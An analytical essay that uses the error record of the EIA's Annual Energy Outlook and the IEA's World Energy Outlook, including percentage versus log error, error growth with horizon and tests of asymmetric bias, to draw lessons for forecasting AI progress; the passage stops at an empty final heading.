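# What the Record of Official Energy Outlooks Teaches About Forecasting AI Progress

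## What energy outlooks and AI forecasts predict, and how their errors are measured

An energy outlook is a set of long-range projections of how much energy a country or the world will produce and consume, from which sources and at what prices. In the two best-known annual series, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the Annual Energy Outlook (AEO), which covers the United States, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the World Energy Outlook (WEO), which covers the world. Both have run long enough for readers to compare old editions with what happened. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) have a much shorter record, so the energy record is worth studying for what it suggests about long-range forecasts of a changing technology. How useful the comparison is depends on what each kind of forecast predicts and how its errors are measured.

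### Who makes the outlooks, and how

The EIA is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. By law, it must report every year on energy supply and consumption, and it needs no other official's approval for its analyses. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) runs to 2050 and lists federal, state and local governments, industry and trade associations among its users. The IEA is an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries and 13 association countries, according to its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025). The IEA has published the WEO annually since 1998. Evans (2026) ranks the series among the most influential yearly accounts of where the global energy system is heading in *IEA*, an article on the newest edition for the specialist publication Carbon Brief.

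The EIA starts each edition of the AEO with assumptions that its model does not calculate. It buys a projection of economic growth from a vendor (S&P Global Market Intelligence for the 2026 edition) and sets its own path for the world oil price. In the EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), that path falls from $69 a barrel in 2025 to $53 in 2026, then climbs to $87 by 2050, all in 2025 dollars. The EIA enters these numbers, along with the laws in force at a cut-off date, into the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), a large program with separate modules for fuel markets, conversion sectors such as electricity, and the sectors that consume energy. It then feeds the energy results back into the vendor's economic model and repeats the process until the results stop changing. According to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), this feedback usually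 changes the starting assumptions only a little. If the growth or oil price assumption is badly off, the error carries through to the rest of the projection.

A "case" is one run of the model under one set of assumptions. The central case, called the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay as they are, so it serves as a control for comparing policies. Side cases change one or two assumptions. In the 2026 edition, US output grows by 1.7% a year in the Reference case, compared with 2.2% and 1.2% in the two economic side cases. Another pair raises or lowers the oil and gas each well yields, undiscovered resources, and the pace of technical improvement by half. A newer side case concerns AI. The Reference case assumes that the stock of AI servers stops growing exponentially in 2040, and data center servers then use 800 terawatt-hours in 2050. In the High Electricity Demand case, the exponential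 growth continues and server power draw also rises faster, so data center servers use 1,440 terawatt-hours in 2050, according to the EIA's case descriptions.

The EIA attaches no probability to any of these cases, so the range from 800 to 1,440 terawatt-hours is not a prediction interval (a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability). Readers cannot tell whether the EIA gives the higher figure a one-in-three chance or a one-in-fifty chance. The width of the range sometimes reflects the modeling tools as much as the uncertainty. For example, NEMS can use only the three economic growth paths that the vendor supplies. The EIA says it is working on cases with much higher and much lower growth.

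The IEA works in a broadly similar way. It takes its growth assumptions from the International Monetary Fund up to 2030 and bases them on forecasts from the consultancy Oxford Economics after that, and its population figures come from the United Nations. But the IEA's model calculates oil prices. If production at a trial price would fall short of demand, the IEA raises the price and recalculates demand, repeating this until the two balance. This matters for scoring because a wrong oil price in the AEO is largely a wrong input, while in the WEO it may also reflect how the model calculated supply and demand.

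The WEO has no single central case. The 2026 edition has three main scenarios, which share the same assumptions about growth and population. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet enacted. According to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), Current Policies also assumes slower progress than Stated Policies in overcoming obstacles to new technology. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario works backwards from a climate target, so it would make no sense to score it against events.

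### Projection and forecast

A projection describes what would happen under given assumptions. A forecast is a best estimate of what will happen, so it has to allow for new laws, new technology and anything else that might change. The EIA publishes forecasts for about two years ahead in its monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook, and projections in the AEO.

A projection and a forecast for the same year can differ widely. The AEO published in April 2026 had an oil price of $53 for 2026, while the EIA's monthly forecast that April was $96, as Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* (2026) reported. (The trade press uses the two words interchangeably, and the headline's "projection" is a forecast in the sense used here.) Part of the gap arose because the AEO's price path came from a model run dated January, while the monthly forecast included the effect of the effective closure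 of the Strait of Hormuz, through which nearly a fifth of the world's oil passes. Still, the EIA could publish both numbers in one month without contradicting itself, because the $53 was an assumption and not its opinion about 2026.

Both agencies insist on the distinction. AEO projections describe what the EIA believes "could happen given specific assumptions", in the words of the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), and the IEA states that none of the WEO's scenarios is a forecast. Readers keep missing the point. In 2026 the EIA renamed its Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline", with no change of method, because people so often took it for the agency's preferred or most likely case. (The editions that auditors and researchers have scored carry the old name.)

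Outsiders still score the projections as forecasts, which is reasonable because people use them that way. *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a think tank critical of the IEA, refers to "IEA forecasts" and warns that relying on them may send political and financial capital to the wrong places. There is also no official alternative for the long run. The 1974 statute behind the AEO calls for short-, medium- and long-term "trends and forecasts under various assumptions", but the EIA stops forecasting after about two years, so anyone who wants its view of American energy in 2040 has only the projection. The EIA also compares its own Reference cases with outcomes in periodic retrospectives, and the title of one table in the 2022 edition includes the phrase "forecast errors".

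The agencies' objection has some force. If Congress passes a new subsidy a year after an edition appears, a miss in that edition may be weak evidence about the quality of the modelling. But laws always change over twenty years, and if we excused every projection whose assumptions had failed, we would have almost nothing left to check. It is sensible to read the scores as a measure of how far wrong someone would have gone by treating the projection as a forecast, without assigning fault for the error.

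### Measuring a miss

The usual measure is percentage error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. In the EIA's example, three editions project values of 11, 12 and 13 for 2010, and the true value turns out to be 10. The errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, and their average is 20%.

Now add dates to that example. Say the 11 came from the 2008 edition, the 12 from 2005 and the 13 from 2000. The horizon, meaning the number of years between a forecast and the outcome it is about, is then 2, 5 and 10 years, and the errors grow with it. (The EIA counts from the first projected year, which usually falls one year before the date on the cover, so its own figures would be 3, 6 and 11.)

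All three projections are also too high. Bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction, and an average of absolute errors doesn't show it. Projections of 8 and 12 would also have an average error of 20%, though one is too low and the other too high. The EIA therefore separately reports how often its projections of each quantity were too high. With enough independent projections and no bias, that share should be about half. The agency adds that a lopsided share only suggests bias, and that confirming it takes a formal test.

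Percentage error works well enough for small misses, but it penalizes large overestimates more than large underestimates. If the outcome is 10, forecasts of 1 and 100 are both wrong by a factor of ten, but their percentage errors are 90% and 900%. For a quantity that cannot go below zero, an underestimate can never miss by more than 100%, while an overestimate has no limit, so a forecaster who wants a good average percentage score has an incentive to lower their forecasts.

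Log error removes the asymmetry. It is the natural logarithm of forecast divided by outcome:

$$e = \ln\left(\frac{F}{A}\right)$$

where $F$ is the forecast and $A$ the actual outcome. The forecast of 1 now scores $\ln(0.1) = -2.30$ and the forecast of 100 scores $\ln(10) = +2.30$. For small misses the two measures nearly agree (the projection of 11 has a log error of 0.095, against 10%). The EIA uses log errors for prices, following a 2017 paper by Lynn Kaack and colleagues, who found that percentage errors in prices spread unevenly around the outcome.

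The choice matters most for anything that grows exponentially. A forecaster might expect a quantity to double every two years when it actually doubles every year, or make the opposite mistake and expect yearly doubling when it actually takes two years.

| Horizon | Forecast too slow: percentage error | Log error | Forecast too fast: percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −50% | −0.69 | +100% | +0.69 |
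| 10 years | −97% | −3.47 | +3,100% | +3.47 |
| 20 years | −99.9% | −6.93 | +102,300% | +6.93 |

The slow forecast is too low by a factor of 32 after ten years and by a factor of about a thousand after twenty, yet the percentage error in the second column barely changes between those years. The log error grows by 0.35 every year, which is the amount by which the forecaster underestimated the annual growth rate.

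Log error requires positive numbers, so it can't be used for net oil imports once a country becomes a net exporter. Percentage error is also unreliable in that case, because it can become extremely large when the outcome is close to zero. Log error is also a poor fit for test scores capped at 100%.

### What AI forecasters predict

AI forecasts predict a much wider range of things than energy projections do. The most prominent kind gives a date for a milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it. Other forecasters define AGI differently, and the definition can shift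 the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of full automation of labor only by 2116.

Besides surveys, such dates come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where the community's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria easier to meet than many definitions. Forecasting tournaments and panels are another source. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of these, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its first results in November 2025. Company leaders also give dates, and as of early 2026 some at the leading laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Forecasts built from models are the most similar to the EIA's. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model uses assumptions about computing power,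 spending and efficiency to estimate when enough computation will be available to match an anchor such as the human brain. It produces a probability distribution over dates, with a median around 2050 in the original version, whereas an AEO case gives a single path.

Other forecasts concern quantities that someone can measure sooner. Forecasters predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. They also extrapolate task length, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. The evaluator METR estimates it for new models. Others project the computing power used in training, which the research group Epoch AI found in 2024 was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a tenfold error equals about a year and a half of growth, so log error is the natural measure for compute, as it is for task length and fast-growing company revenue.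 Errors in dates are better measured in years. If something forecast for 2047 arrives in 2030, the error is 17 years, and dividing that by 2030 to get "0.8%" would be meaningless.

Economic forecasts are even further removed from the technology itself. Companies project their own revenue, and economists predict effects on productivity and jobs, which may trail the technology by years. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045, both of whom could be right.

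AI forecasting has the same problem with projections, though they are mostly not labeled as projections. Someone who extends a trend in compute or task length is saying what happens if the trend holds, but readers take it for a forecast. A survey answer or a market price is a forecast, because it is supposed to allow for everything, including new regulation or a slump in investment.

AI has no forecast series like the AEO. In its 2022 retrospective, the EIA could compare projections of 27 quantities across editions from 1994 onwards, and it checked nearly all of these quantities against its own published statistics. Because the agency kept projecting the same quantities, each has many projections at many horizons. No official body does this for AI. Surveys repeat some of their questions, but the milestones they ask about are mostly still in the future. Sarma and colleagues report that leading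 benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which is too soon to measure a ten-year forecast error, and they list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Energy agencies never attach probabilities to their cases. AI forecasters often do state probabilities, but so far they have few long-range outcomes to check them against.

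## The US agency's audits of its own projections

Since 1996, the EIA has compared its old projections with what happened, at first every year and later after every second edition. Its September 2022 audit is the most useful for studying how errors grow, because it includes a table of errors by forecast horizon. In it, the EIA compares the Reference case projections from every AEO from 1994 to 2022 with actual results for each year through 2021. The EIA starts with the 1994 edition because that was the first it produced with NEMS.

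For most quantities, this gives 396 comparisons, each pairing one edition with one year. Electricity generation by source has only 136, because the EIA started those comparisons with the 2007 edition. Wind and solar together supplied less than 1% of US generation until then. The scores can shift slightly between audits because statisticians revise the figures for past years.

### How far off, and in which direction

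The 2022 audit gives two numbers for each quantity, the average size of the percentage error and the share of projections that were too high. These are some of them, with prices adjusted for inflation:

| Quantity | Average absolute error | Share of projections too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
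| Electricity price | 9.8% | 31.6% |
| Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions | 14.6% | 79.8% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| Oil price | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Gas price for power plants | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |
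| Net petroleum imports | 487.5% | 73.5% |

The EIA's projections of total energy consumption were much more accurate than its projections of fuel prices. The agency says this is because people keep cars, appliances and industrial equipment for many years, so energy use changes slowly even when prices jump. Nuclear output is also steady because the plants last a long time and run at a stable rate.

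The second column is more worrying. Unbiased projections would be too high about half the time, but 133 of the 136 projections for coal-fired generation were too high, and about four in five solar projections were too low. The direction of these errors partly results from how the EIA defines the Reference case. For example, that case assumes that tax credits for wind and solar will expire on schedule, although Congress has repeatedly extended them.

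The errors for different power sources are also connected. In the model, generation from all sources must add up to demand, so overestimating coal usually means underestimating something else. The overestimate of coal and the underestimates of gas, wind and solar are therefore largely the same mistake counted several times. The average miss was 513 billion kilowatt-hours for coal, 281 billion for gas, 74 billion for wind and 38 billion for solar. Solar's error was nearly as large as coal's in percentage terms, but less than a tenth as large in kilowatt-hours.

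In one sentence, the EIA mistakenly describes its projections of gas-fired generation as "higher than actuals" by about 19.8%. That figure is an average of absolute errors, which doesn't show whether projections were too high or too low, and only 11 of the 136 projections were too high. Earlier in the same paragraph, the EIA correctly lists gas among the sources it mostly underestimated.

The direction of an error can also change over time. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, an older audit of the 1982 to 2008 editions, found that the 1991 to 1997 editions had underestimated electricity sales for nearly every year. Most sales projections made since 2000 have been too high. Someone who noticed the earlier pattern in the late 1990s and began adding a few percent to the agency's figures would have made the later errors worse. Similarly, the EIA almost always overestimated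 coal prices before the 1999 edition and underestimated them for years afterwards.

The older audit also tried to measure whether NEMS had improved the projections. Average errors were smaller for the NEMS editions than for the whole series in 13 of 21 comparisons, but the share of overestimates moved closer to half in only 8. Even the 13 are weak evidence of better modeling, because the NEMS editions were then at most about fourteen years old and their projections had had less time to go wrong.

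### How errors grow with the horizon

The 2022 audit addresses this problem in a separate table that sorts the errors by horizon. For each horizon, the EIA gives the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they typically lie from their own average. By the EIA's count, horizon zero in the 2018 edition is 2017, which was already ending when the agency finished its work.

| Quantity | 0 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
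|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 0.8% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Total energy consumption | 0.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 1.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Coal consumption | 2.1% | 21.4% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| Crude oil production | 1.7% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Oil price (log error) | 0.046 | 0.617 | 0.808 | 0.515 |
| Gas price (log error) | 0.054 | 0.530 | 0.660 | 0.493 |

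The log errors in the last two rows are easier to understand as factors. At ten years the oil figure is 0.808, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{0.808} = 2.24$. If the EIA projects a price of $80 ten years ahead, a band of one standard deviation runs from $80 / 2.24$ to $80 \times 2.24$, or about $36 to $179. If log errors are normally distributed with no bias, the price should fall outside that band about one time in three.

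The ten-year oil projections were 28% too low on average (a mean log error of −0.33). Correcting for this bias would move the band up to roughly $50 to $250, but I would be wary of doing so because the average combines two very different periods. The 1995 to 2005 editions all projected ten-year prices that were too low, by 28% to 71%, and the 2006 to 2012 editions all projected prices that were too high, by 14% to 215%.

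How fast should errors widen? It depends on what goes wrong. Suppose the growth of some quantity differs from the forecast by $u_t$ in year $t$. The log error after $h$ years is then the sum of these yearly differences, apart from its sign:

$$e_h = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_h$$

Suppose first that the differences are independent shocks, such as a cold winter one year and a strike the next, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of independent shocks add, so after $h$ years the variance is $h\sigma^2$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. Errors grow more slowly than the horizon because positive and negative shocks partly cancel. If $\sigma$ is 2%, the standard deviation is 4.5% after five years and 7.7% after fifteen.

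If the forecaster instead gets the growth rate wrong by the same amount $d$ every year, the errors don't cancel, and the total error after $h$ years is $dh$. A mistake of one percentage point a year leads to an error of about 5% after five years and about 15% after fifteen. The forecaster in the earlier example made this kind of mistake by expecting a quantity to double every two years when it doubled every year.

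Real forecasts suffer from both. If the growth-rate mistake varies between editions with standard deviation $\tau$, the spread of errors at horizon $h$ is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 h + \tau^2 h^2}$$

The first term matters more at short horizons and the second at long ones, with the changeover at $h = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ years.

Electricity sales are much closer to the second pattern. Their spread is 4.6% at five years, 8.6% at ten and 12.3% at fifteen. Starting from the same five-year figure, square-root growth would give 6.5% at ten years and 8.0% at fifteen, while proportional growth would give 9.2% and 13.8%. The spread rises by 3.8 points in the first five years, 4.0 in the next five and 3.7 in the last five, which is nearly a straight line. A rough fit of the combined formula, allowing for the small error at the start, gives yearly shocks of about 1.1% and growth-rate mistakes of about 0.8 points.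 With those values, the growth-rate mistakes already contribute more to the variance than the shocks after two years, and they account for almost 90% of it after fifteen. The spread for coal consumption also widens in nearly a straight line.

The 2005 edition is a good example. It started from the correct figure for 2004 and projected that electricity sales would grow by 1.9% a year to 2021, but they grew by only 0.4%. The projection was 11% too high after five years, 17% after ten and 26% after fifteen. Some of this came from a single event, since the error jumped from 5% to 11% in the recession year of 2009. But the gap kept widening long after the recession ended. (The same edition assumed that the economy would grow by about 3.2% a year to 2021, against an actual 1.9%.)

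Errors in oil price projections grow more like the square root of the horizon, at least up to ten years. Square-root growth from the five-year figure of 0.617 would give 0.87 at ten years, and proportional growth would give 1.23. The actual figure is 0.81. That makes sense for a price hit by a succession of large surprises in both directions. The fuel with the worst five-year record therefore isn't necessarily the one whose errors will grow fastest after that.

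A forecaster whose five-year errors are around 5% should expect fifteen-year errors of 9% if shocks are the main problem, and 15% if growth rates are. Anyone estimating long-range errors from a short record alone may not be able to tell which is the main problem.

### Traps in the error statistics

It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from these tables, even though the EIA's arithmetic is mostly fine.

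The averages in the first table combine all horizons. The average error for electricity sales is 7.4%, but in the yearly tables it is 0.7% at a horizon of zero and 14.8% at fifteen years. Someone who took 7.4% as the likely error of a fifteen-year projection would underestimate it by half. The mix of horizons also differs between rows, with an average of about eight years for most quantities but only five for generation by source. The 48.8% for coal-fired generation therefore isn't directly comparable with the 36.0% for coal consumption, because it comes from shorter horizons.

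In the table by horizon, the spread for oil prices falls from 0.81 at ten years to 0.52 at fifteen because fewer editions are old enough to have a fifteen-year outcome. I don't think it shows that oil prices are easier to predict further ahead. Nineteen editions have a ten-year outcome for the oil price, but only fourteen have a fifteen-year outcome. The missing five are those of 2008 to 2012, whose ten-year price projections were all too high. Without those five, the spread at ten years is 0.54, almost the same as at fifteen.

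Even nineteen overstates the number of independent observations, because consecutive editions share similar assumptions and are then affected by the same events. The ten-year oil errors amount to roughly two observations, one from a long period when prices rose more than the EIA expected and one from another when they fell short of its projections.

The standard deviation also leaves out any error that all the editions share, because it measures distance from the average error, which can be huge. Solar generation is the clearest case. In the table by horizon, its standard deviation is 14.2% at zero years, 11.8% at five, 6.0% at ten and 0.2% at fourteen. Only two editions reach fourteen years. According to the yearly figures, the 2007 edition was 97.4% too low for 2020, and the 2008 edition was 97.2% too low for 2021. The standard deviation is close to zero because the two errors are nearly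 the same, even though both editions missed nearly all the solar power that the country went on to generate.

Six editions can be checked at ten years, and their average error is −87.5%. Percentages make these errors look more alike than they are, since an edition that was too low by a factor of 20 has an error of −95% and one that was too low by a factor of 5 has an error of −81%. When errors are measured in logs, the spread for solar widens with the horizon, as one would expect, from about 0.12 at zero years to 0.60 at ten.

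A better summary is the root-mean-square error, which combines the bias and the spread:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{(average error)}^2 + \text{(standard deviation)}^2$$

This gives about 88% for solar at ten years, compared with a standard deviation of 6%. For oil prices, it gives a little under 0.9 at ten years and about 0.8 at fifteen, so most of the apparent improvement disappears. The fifteen-year oil projections had a small spread mainly because thirteen of the fourteen were too low. The figure for electricity sales at fifteen years is also worse, at 17% instead of 12.3%.

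The last problem is that percentage errors become huge when the actual value is close to zero. Net petroleum imports have an average error of 487.5%, by far the largest in the audit. These projections were certainly bad, since every Reference case from 1998 to 2018 had the United States as a net importer through 2020, and the country became a net exporter in late 2019. But the percentage is a very poor measure of how bad they were. Net imports in 2021 were −60 million barrels, while the 2003 edition had projected 6,598 million, which the EIA's formula counts as an error of −11,111%.

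The minus sign is also wrong, because the projection was far too high. Dividing by a negative outcome flips the sign of the error, so the EIA's method treats many overestimates for 2020 and 2021 as underestimates. A recount in barrels raises the share of projections that were too high from 73.5% to about 83%. Comparing the miss with something stable, such as total consumption, would be more informative. The average miss for 2021 was 2,874 million barrels, a very large error equal to about 40% of the petroleum the country consumed that year.

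### The edition released in 2026

The EIA released its next audit, the Retrospective 2025, in March 2026, three and a half years after the previous one, and has not set a date for another. It found the same broad pattern as before. Energy consumption grew more slowly than it had projected, coal declined faster, and wind, solar, and domestic oil and gas production all grew faster. Nuclear generation stayed relatively close to the projections.

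The attention to side cases is new. It is useful because readers often treat the range between the high and low cases as a measure of uncertainty, and outcomes for some quantities fell outside that range. Coal consumption fell faster than in the Reference case and most of the alternatives. In some years gas production exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case. The High Economic Growth cases were often further off on coal than the Reference case, because they added coal demand while actual consumption was falling.

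The findings on oil production and imports are less clear. The EIA reports that the high and low supply cases "generally bounded actual outcomes", but also that even the projections with more optimistic assumptions underestimated how fast production would grow and net imports would fall. These statements could both be true if they refer to different editions or years. The EIA does not provide a table of how often outcomes fell outside the range, which would have resolved the question.

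The new edition has no error tables. The EIA replaced the average errors, the shares of overestimates and the standard deviations by horizon with charts of past projections against history, a short commentary and a data file. The commentary is hard to check without the numbers. For example, the EIA now describes electricity prices as generally close to, or slightly below, its Reference case projections. But in the 2022 tables, actual prices were higher than about two thirds of the projections from the 2005 and later editions. The years since 2021, or a different adjustment for inflation, might explain the difference, but readers can't tell from the commentary.

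It should still be possible to calculate error by horizon from the data file. The EIA's *dash-benchmark* (2024), the public code for viewing an earlier version of the file, shows how the agency arranges the data. Each row has an edition, a case and a year, and the observed history appears as a case named "Actual". The file covers the same quantities as the 2022 audit. Readers can therefore match each projection with its outcome, subtract the edition's first projected year from the year of the outcome, and group the errors by the result. Because the file includes side cases, they can also count how often the outcome fell between the high and low cases, which the 2022 tables did not allow.

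The main loss is at long horizons, because the file starts with the 2005 edition. The history in the charts runs to 2024, according to the EIA's *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026). With outcomes up to that year, only six editions in the file have reached a fifteen-year horizon. If the file went back to 1994, seventeen would have.

The missing editions also include those that underestimated electricity sales. The 1994 edition did so in every year it covered, and the next three did so in most years, while the 2005 to 2010 editions have overestimated sales in nearly every year since. Someone who used only the new file would probably conclude that the EIA always overestimates electricity demand. The 2022 audit still lists the older projections year by year, so an analyst can add them back by hand.

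## Statistical tests of whether the bias is real, stable or deliberate

Economists have formally tested the EIA's projections for bias since the early 2000s. Some also tried to work out from the errors whether any bias was deliberate.

### What a rational forecast has to satisfy

Economists call a forecast rational if its maker could not have improved it with the information available at the time. Whether a change improves a forecast depends on the loss function, which assigns a penalty to an error of each size and direction. The usual choice is squared error, which treats an overestimate and an equal underestimate alike and penalizes large misses heavily. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

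This has two consequences that anyone can check. The errors should average zero in the long run, because a forecaster who was usually 3% too low could have added 3%. Past errors also shouldn't help to predict later ones. If a forecast that was too low one year made the next year's likely to be too low as well, the forecaster missed a useful clue. (Some correlation is unavoidable at longer horizons. Someone making a five-year forecast in 2005 doesn't yet know how the five-year forecast from 2004 will turn out, so a single shock can spoil both.)

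In *The Rationality of EIA Forecasts under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss* (2005, published in *Resource and Energy Economics* in 2007), Auffhammer checked these conditions for the AEO's Reference case. He used only the projections for the year of publication and the year after, from 1985 to 2003. Longer horizons would have shrunk an already small sample, and EIA staff told him that the definitions of many series had changed. He had about 17 comparisons for each of 16 series. He ran 128 tests under squared error, varying the series, the horizon and the information that might have predicted the errors, and rejected rationality in 95 of them.

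### When a biased forecast is the best one

But a forecaster may have good reasons to miss on one side. If a power shortage does more damage than a surplus, a planner would rather have a demand forecast that is too high than one that is too low. Auffhammer therefore replaced squared error with a loss function that allows for such preferences:

$$L(e) = [a + (1-2a)\cdot 1(e<0)]\,|e|^p$$

Here $e$ is the outcome minus the forecast, so its sign is the opposite of that of the EIA's percentage errors. The term $1(e<0)$ equals 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. An underestimate therefore has weight $a$ and an overestimate has weight $1-a$, and these are equal when $a = 0.5$. The loss is proportional to the size of the error if $p = 1$ and to its square if $p = 2$.

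The best forecast is easy to find when $p = 1$. Suppose the forecaster is considering raising the forecast $f$ by one small unit, and let $F(f)$ be the probability that the outcome falls below $f$. Raising the forecast saves $a$ if the outcome is above it and costs $1-a$ if the outcome is below it. It is worth doing as long as

$$a\,[1-F(f)] > (1-a)\,F(f)$$

which simplifies to $F(f) < a$. The forecaster should stop at the point where $F(f) = a$, known as the $a$-quantile. If an underestimate costs three times as much as an overestimate, then $a/(1-a) = 3$ and $a = 0.75$, so a rational forecaster would report a number that outcomes fall below 75% of the time.

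For example, suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 120, and each unit of shortage costs 3 while each unit of surplus costs 1. A forecast of 110, the average, has an expected cost of 10. A forecast of 115 lowers the expected cost to 7.5, and a forecast of 120 raises it back to 10.

Auffhammer then ran this reasoning backwards. He assumed that the EIA's forecasts were rational and estimated the $a$ that would make them so. In the simplest version with $p = 1$, the estimate is just the share of forecasts that were too high. The same-year forecasts of energy intensity, meaning energy used per dollar of gross domestic product (GDP), were too high 15 times out of 17, which gives $a = 0.88$. These are his estimates for all 16 series:

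| Series | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Petroleum consumption | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Natural gas consumption | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Coal consumption | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Electricity sales | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Crude oil production | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Natural gas production | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Coal production | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Net petroleum imports | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Net natural gas imports | 0.24 | 0.38 |
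| World oil price | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Natural gas price at the well | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Coal price for power plants | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Electricity price | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GDP | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Energy intensity | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The estimates for coal prices, electricity prices, GDP and energy intensity differ clearly from 0.5 in every version of the test. For the oil price, the evidence of asymmetry disappears at the one-year horizon. Auffhammer's abstract also lists gas prices among the asymmetric series, but his estimates for them are close to 0.5.

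If preferences explain the energy intensity record, they are strong ones. An $a$ of 0.88 means that an underestimate costs about seven times as much as an overestimate, and with $p = 2$ the ratio reaches roughly 400 in some versions. (Auffhammer's text at one point has overestimates as the costly error, which is the reverse of what his formula implies.)

His significance levels also need some care. For electricity sales, with 4 overestimates in 17 years, he reports a standard error of 0.18. The usual formula for a share $a$ of $n$ years, $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, gives 0.10. His figure matches $a(1-a)$, without the square root or the division by $n$, and so do his other standard errors for the simplest version. This makes some records look less unusual than they are. He reports a p-value of 0.14 for electricity sales, but a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided only about one time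 in twenty.

### Other explanations for a lopsided record

A low p-value makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone preferred to err in one direction. The estimate of $a$ is essentially a count of overestimates, so it would be the same whatever caused them.

The EIA might reasonably prefer to err by predicting too small a fall in energy intensity, because if it predicted a large fall that didn't happen, the country might not have planned for enough fuel. Auffhammer also asked EIA staff how they choose what to publish. The modelers in charge of each part of NEMS discuss their assumptions in a series of meetings. Senior officials see the later rounds, but the modelers largely decide. He concluded that any asymmetries probably reflect individual modelers' preferences and not a policy set by senior officials.

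Auffhammer's own findings, though, make it hard to attribute the bias in energy intensity to the EIA's preferences, because it came from a GDP error that other forecasters seem to have shared. The EIA calculates energy intensity by dividing projected consumption by projected GDP. Auffhammer found no asymmetry in consumption, so the bias had to come from GDP. The EIA bought its GDP forecasts from a consulting firm and adjusted them after looking at other published forecasts. Its growth rates were slightly higher than those of the three other forecasters he compared, so those forecasters would have underestimated GDP by even more.

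Part of the GDP error was in the starting data. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) found that the EIA's GDP figures were already too low in the base year, the last year for which it had data. The EIA's older audit shows how revisions to GDP can cause this. Government statisticians made major revisions in 1985, 1991, 1995 and 1999, which changed definitions and added components. Any projection made before a revision looks wrong from the start when scored against the revised figures, and it looks wrong in the same direction year after year. The forecaster couldn't have learned from the earlier errors because the revision hadn't happened yet.

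The errors in coal and electricity price forecasts may also have a simpler explanation. Coal mining productivity rose by an average of 6.4% a year from 1985 to 2000, and the EIA's models before 1994 did not represent it explicitly. Rail rates for coal also fell. The EIA therefore overestimated coal prices, and since fuel made up roughly 40% to 50% of the electricity price in its models, it overestimated electricity prices too. The four clearest asymmetries may come from two mistakes, one about GDP and one about coal.

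Required assumptions can have the same effect. A 1978 law restricted the use of natural gas in power plants, and the EIA had to assume that the law would stay in force. Gas use rose sharply after its repeal in 1987. Editions published before or just after the repeal underestimated gas consumption in 2000 by much more than later editions did.

The last possibility is a run of related shocks. A fair coin would land on the same side at least 15 times out of 17 only about once in 400 attempts, but that calculation assumes independent tosses. Errors in energy intensity had a correlation of 0.79 from one year to the next. A common rule of thumb is that $n$ observations with a year-to-year correlation of $r$ tell us as much about their average as

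$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. For 17 observations and a correlation of 0.79, that is about two. Two misses on the same side would not convince anyone of anything.

Auffhammer also tested whether the forecasts were rational given the estimated preferences. He rejected rationality in only 10 of 96 cases with $p = 1$, and in 13 of 96 with $p = 2$. This is weaker support for rationality than it sounds, because choosing the best-fitting $a$ removes the average bias from any series, so the test only checks whether past information could have predicted the exceptions. The energy intensity series had only two exceptions in 17 years.

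*Testing the rationality of DOE's energy price forecasts under asymmetric loss preferences* (Mamatzakis and Koutsomanoli-Filippaki, 2014) applied the same method to official US price forecasts from 1997 to 2012 and also found asymmetry for most fuels, "with preferences leaning towards optimism". The same objection applies, because the errors alone don't show whether the cause was optimism or a faulty model.

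### Large errors behind small ones

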